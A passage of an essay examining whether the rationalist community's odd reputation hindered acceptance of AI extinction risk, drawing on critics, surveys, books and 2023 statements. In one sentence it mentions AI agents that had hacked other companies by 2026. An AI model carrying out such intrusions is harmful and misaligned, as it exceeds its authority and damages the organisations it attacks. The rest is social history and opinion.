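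The Singularity Institute's history supports part of this criticism, since the institute grew out of transhumanist circles and at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded in the name of safety and became leaders in the AI race. Gebru and Torres were right to ask who benefits when a company warns about the dangers of its own product.

The acronym groups together people who disagree sharply. Writers have applied it both to the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared slowing AI to murder, and to Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop its development. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never in his life "met a cosmist". The philosopher Seth Lazar called the account highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder". Lazar's objection is stronger, since researchers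 wanted to match human intelligence decades before the Extropians had a mailing list. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, another critical account of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) traces strong claims and bold predictions back to the field's early days.

An idea's origins are also weak evidence about whether a machine could escape its makers' control. Gebru and Torres are closer to their targets on policy than either side admits. Like MIRI, they want researchers to stop trying to build general AI, though for different reasons.

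Their supporters often add that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased software. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic AI risk became more worried about it, but were no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they can't show whether legislators or grant-makers have to choose between the two concerns.

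### Books and reporting in 2025 and 2026

Journalists also compared the community with a religion, a comparison already familiar to scholars. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats thought experiments about the Singularity as "implicit religion" and compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one could lose by not believing. When Metz returned to the subject in 2025, Greg Epstein, who studies religion, told him that with billions at stake and so much influence, the community did not need to be much more "cult-y" to be a cult. But any successful lobby has money and influence. Cults are dangerous because they control their members, and the evidence of such control comes from a few small groups.

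Two books published in 2025 criticised the wider movement. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks both the predictions and the people who made them. He argues, for instance, that exponential trends such as the growth of computing power always end. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* describes OpenAI's internal quarrels as a contest between "boomers" and "doomers" who shared a faith in general AI, and much of the book is about the workers and communities harmed by AI development. Together, the books showed readers why someone might reject the warning on its merits, or reject the companies while taking some dangers seriously.

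In 2026 reporters and opponents began looking into the backgrounds of people who called for a slowdown, including Jacob Coxon and the organisers of the employees' open letter. The connections they found were worth reporting but did not stop the warnings from spreading, because by then anyone could point to the AI agents that had hacked other companies.

### What surveys and public statements can show

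Surveys of machine-learning researchers are the obvious place to look for the community's effect, and the best-known series comes from the community itself. Katja Grace, a longtime rationalist writer, founded AI Impacts, which began as a MIRI project. She and her colleagues surveyed authors at leading conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, on the scale of human extinction.

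In the first two surveys, respondents also read an argument for AI risk by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, and were asked whether it pointed to an important problem. In 2016, 39% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 58% did. So many specialists took the argument seriously when it came with a respected name. However, at most about a fifth of the people Grace's team invited replied, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

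A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, though most of them had presumably never heard of LessWrong. None of these surveys separates the effect of the community's reputation from other influences on opinion, above all what AI could do at the time. A researcher could test that effect directly by showing comparable groups the same argument under different names, such as Russell's and Yudkowsky's, or with and without a paragraph about Roko's basilisk.

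The White House's responses to two warnings about AI in 2023 allow a rough comparison between messengers. In March a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, including its prediction that everyone on Earth would die. The question drew laughter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she answered that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. But the message had changed as well as the messengers. A call to make extinction risk a priority is much easier to accept than a prediction of certain death, and Jean-Pierre might have laughed at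 Hinton too if he had said what Yudkowsky said.

Some powerful people dismissed the danger by attacking those who feared it. In June 2023 Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had turned into a cult. He had other reasons to reject that concern, since he invested in AI companies and thought the idea that a machine would want to kill anyone was a category error. In September 2026 Trump objected that limits on AI would help China.

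The scientists who changed their minds did not blame the community either. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio gave a similar reason, and added that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could do great harm. People's accounts of their own reasons aren't fully reliable, and few scientists would want to admit ignoring an argument because its author seemed odd. But both men changed their minds just after the technology changed, and the rationalists had not become any less odd since 2015.

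### Whether the association delayed acceptance

The community's reputation probably did not delay the 2023 statements on AI risk by much, since hardly any prominent scientist would have signed one before AI systems impressed them. Respected scientists had given the same warning long before the rationalists existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Neither warning started a field of research or led governments to discuss the danger.

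Researchers at the start of their careers may have been more affected. LessWrong's account of the basilisk includes a disagreement about how openly to present strange ideas. Peter Hurford argued that a speaker has a limited number of "weirdness points", so someone who promotes several strange ideas at once will persuade people of none. By that reasoning, the institute should have talked about AI and left out cryonics and acausal blackmail. Ozy Frantz answered that someone who looks conventional attracts a conventional audience, which will be dismayed when it hears the strange idea. Grace thought the right amount of weirdness depends on whom one wants to reach.

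Hurford and Frantz could both be right about different years. Before 2014, AI risk offered few jobs, little money and hardly any colleagues, so anyone who worked on it had to tolerate a great deal of strangeness. An audience that enjoyed odd ideas was a good place to look for recruits. Later, when scientists and politicians wanted arguments, vocabulary and proposals, the people who had read the blogs had them ready. The congressman Greg Casar is said to have taken his fear of extinction directly from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By then strangeness was less useful, and opponents could quote the old stories.

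If the community put people off AI risk, they were most likely computer scientists who first heard of it between 2010 and 2014, after Roko's basilisk and before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave them another introduction. If a few dozen of them turned away, the field may have lost as many people as it had at the time. They would now be mid-career, and researchers could still survey them about when they first heard of AI risk, from whom, and what they thought of the people who told them.
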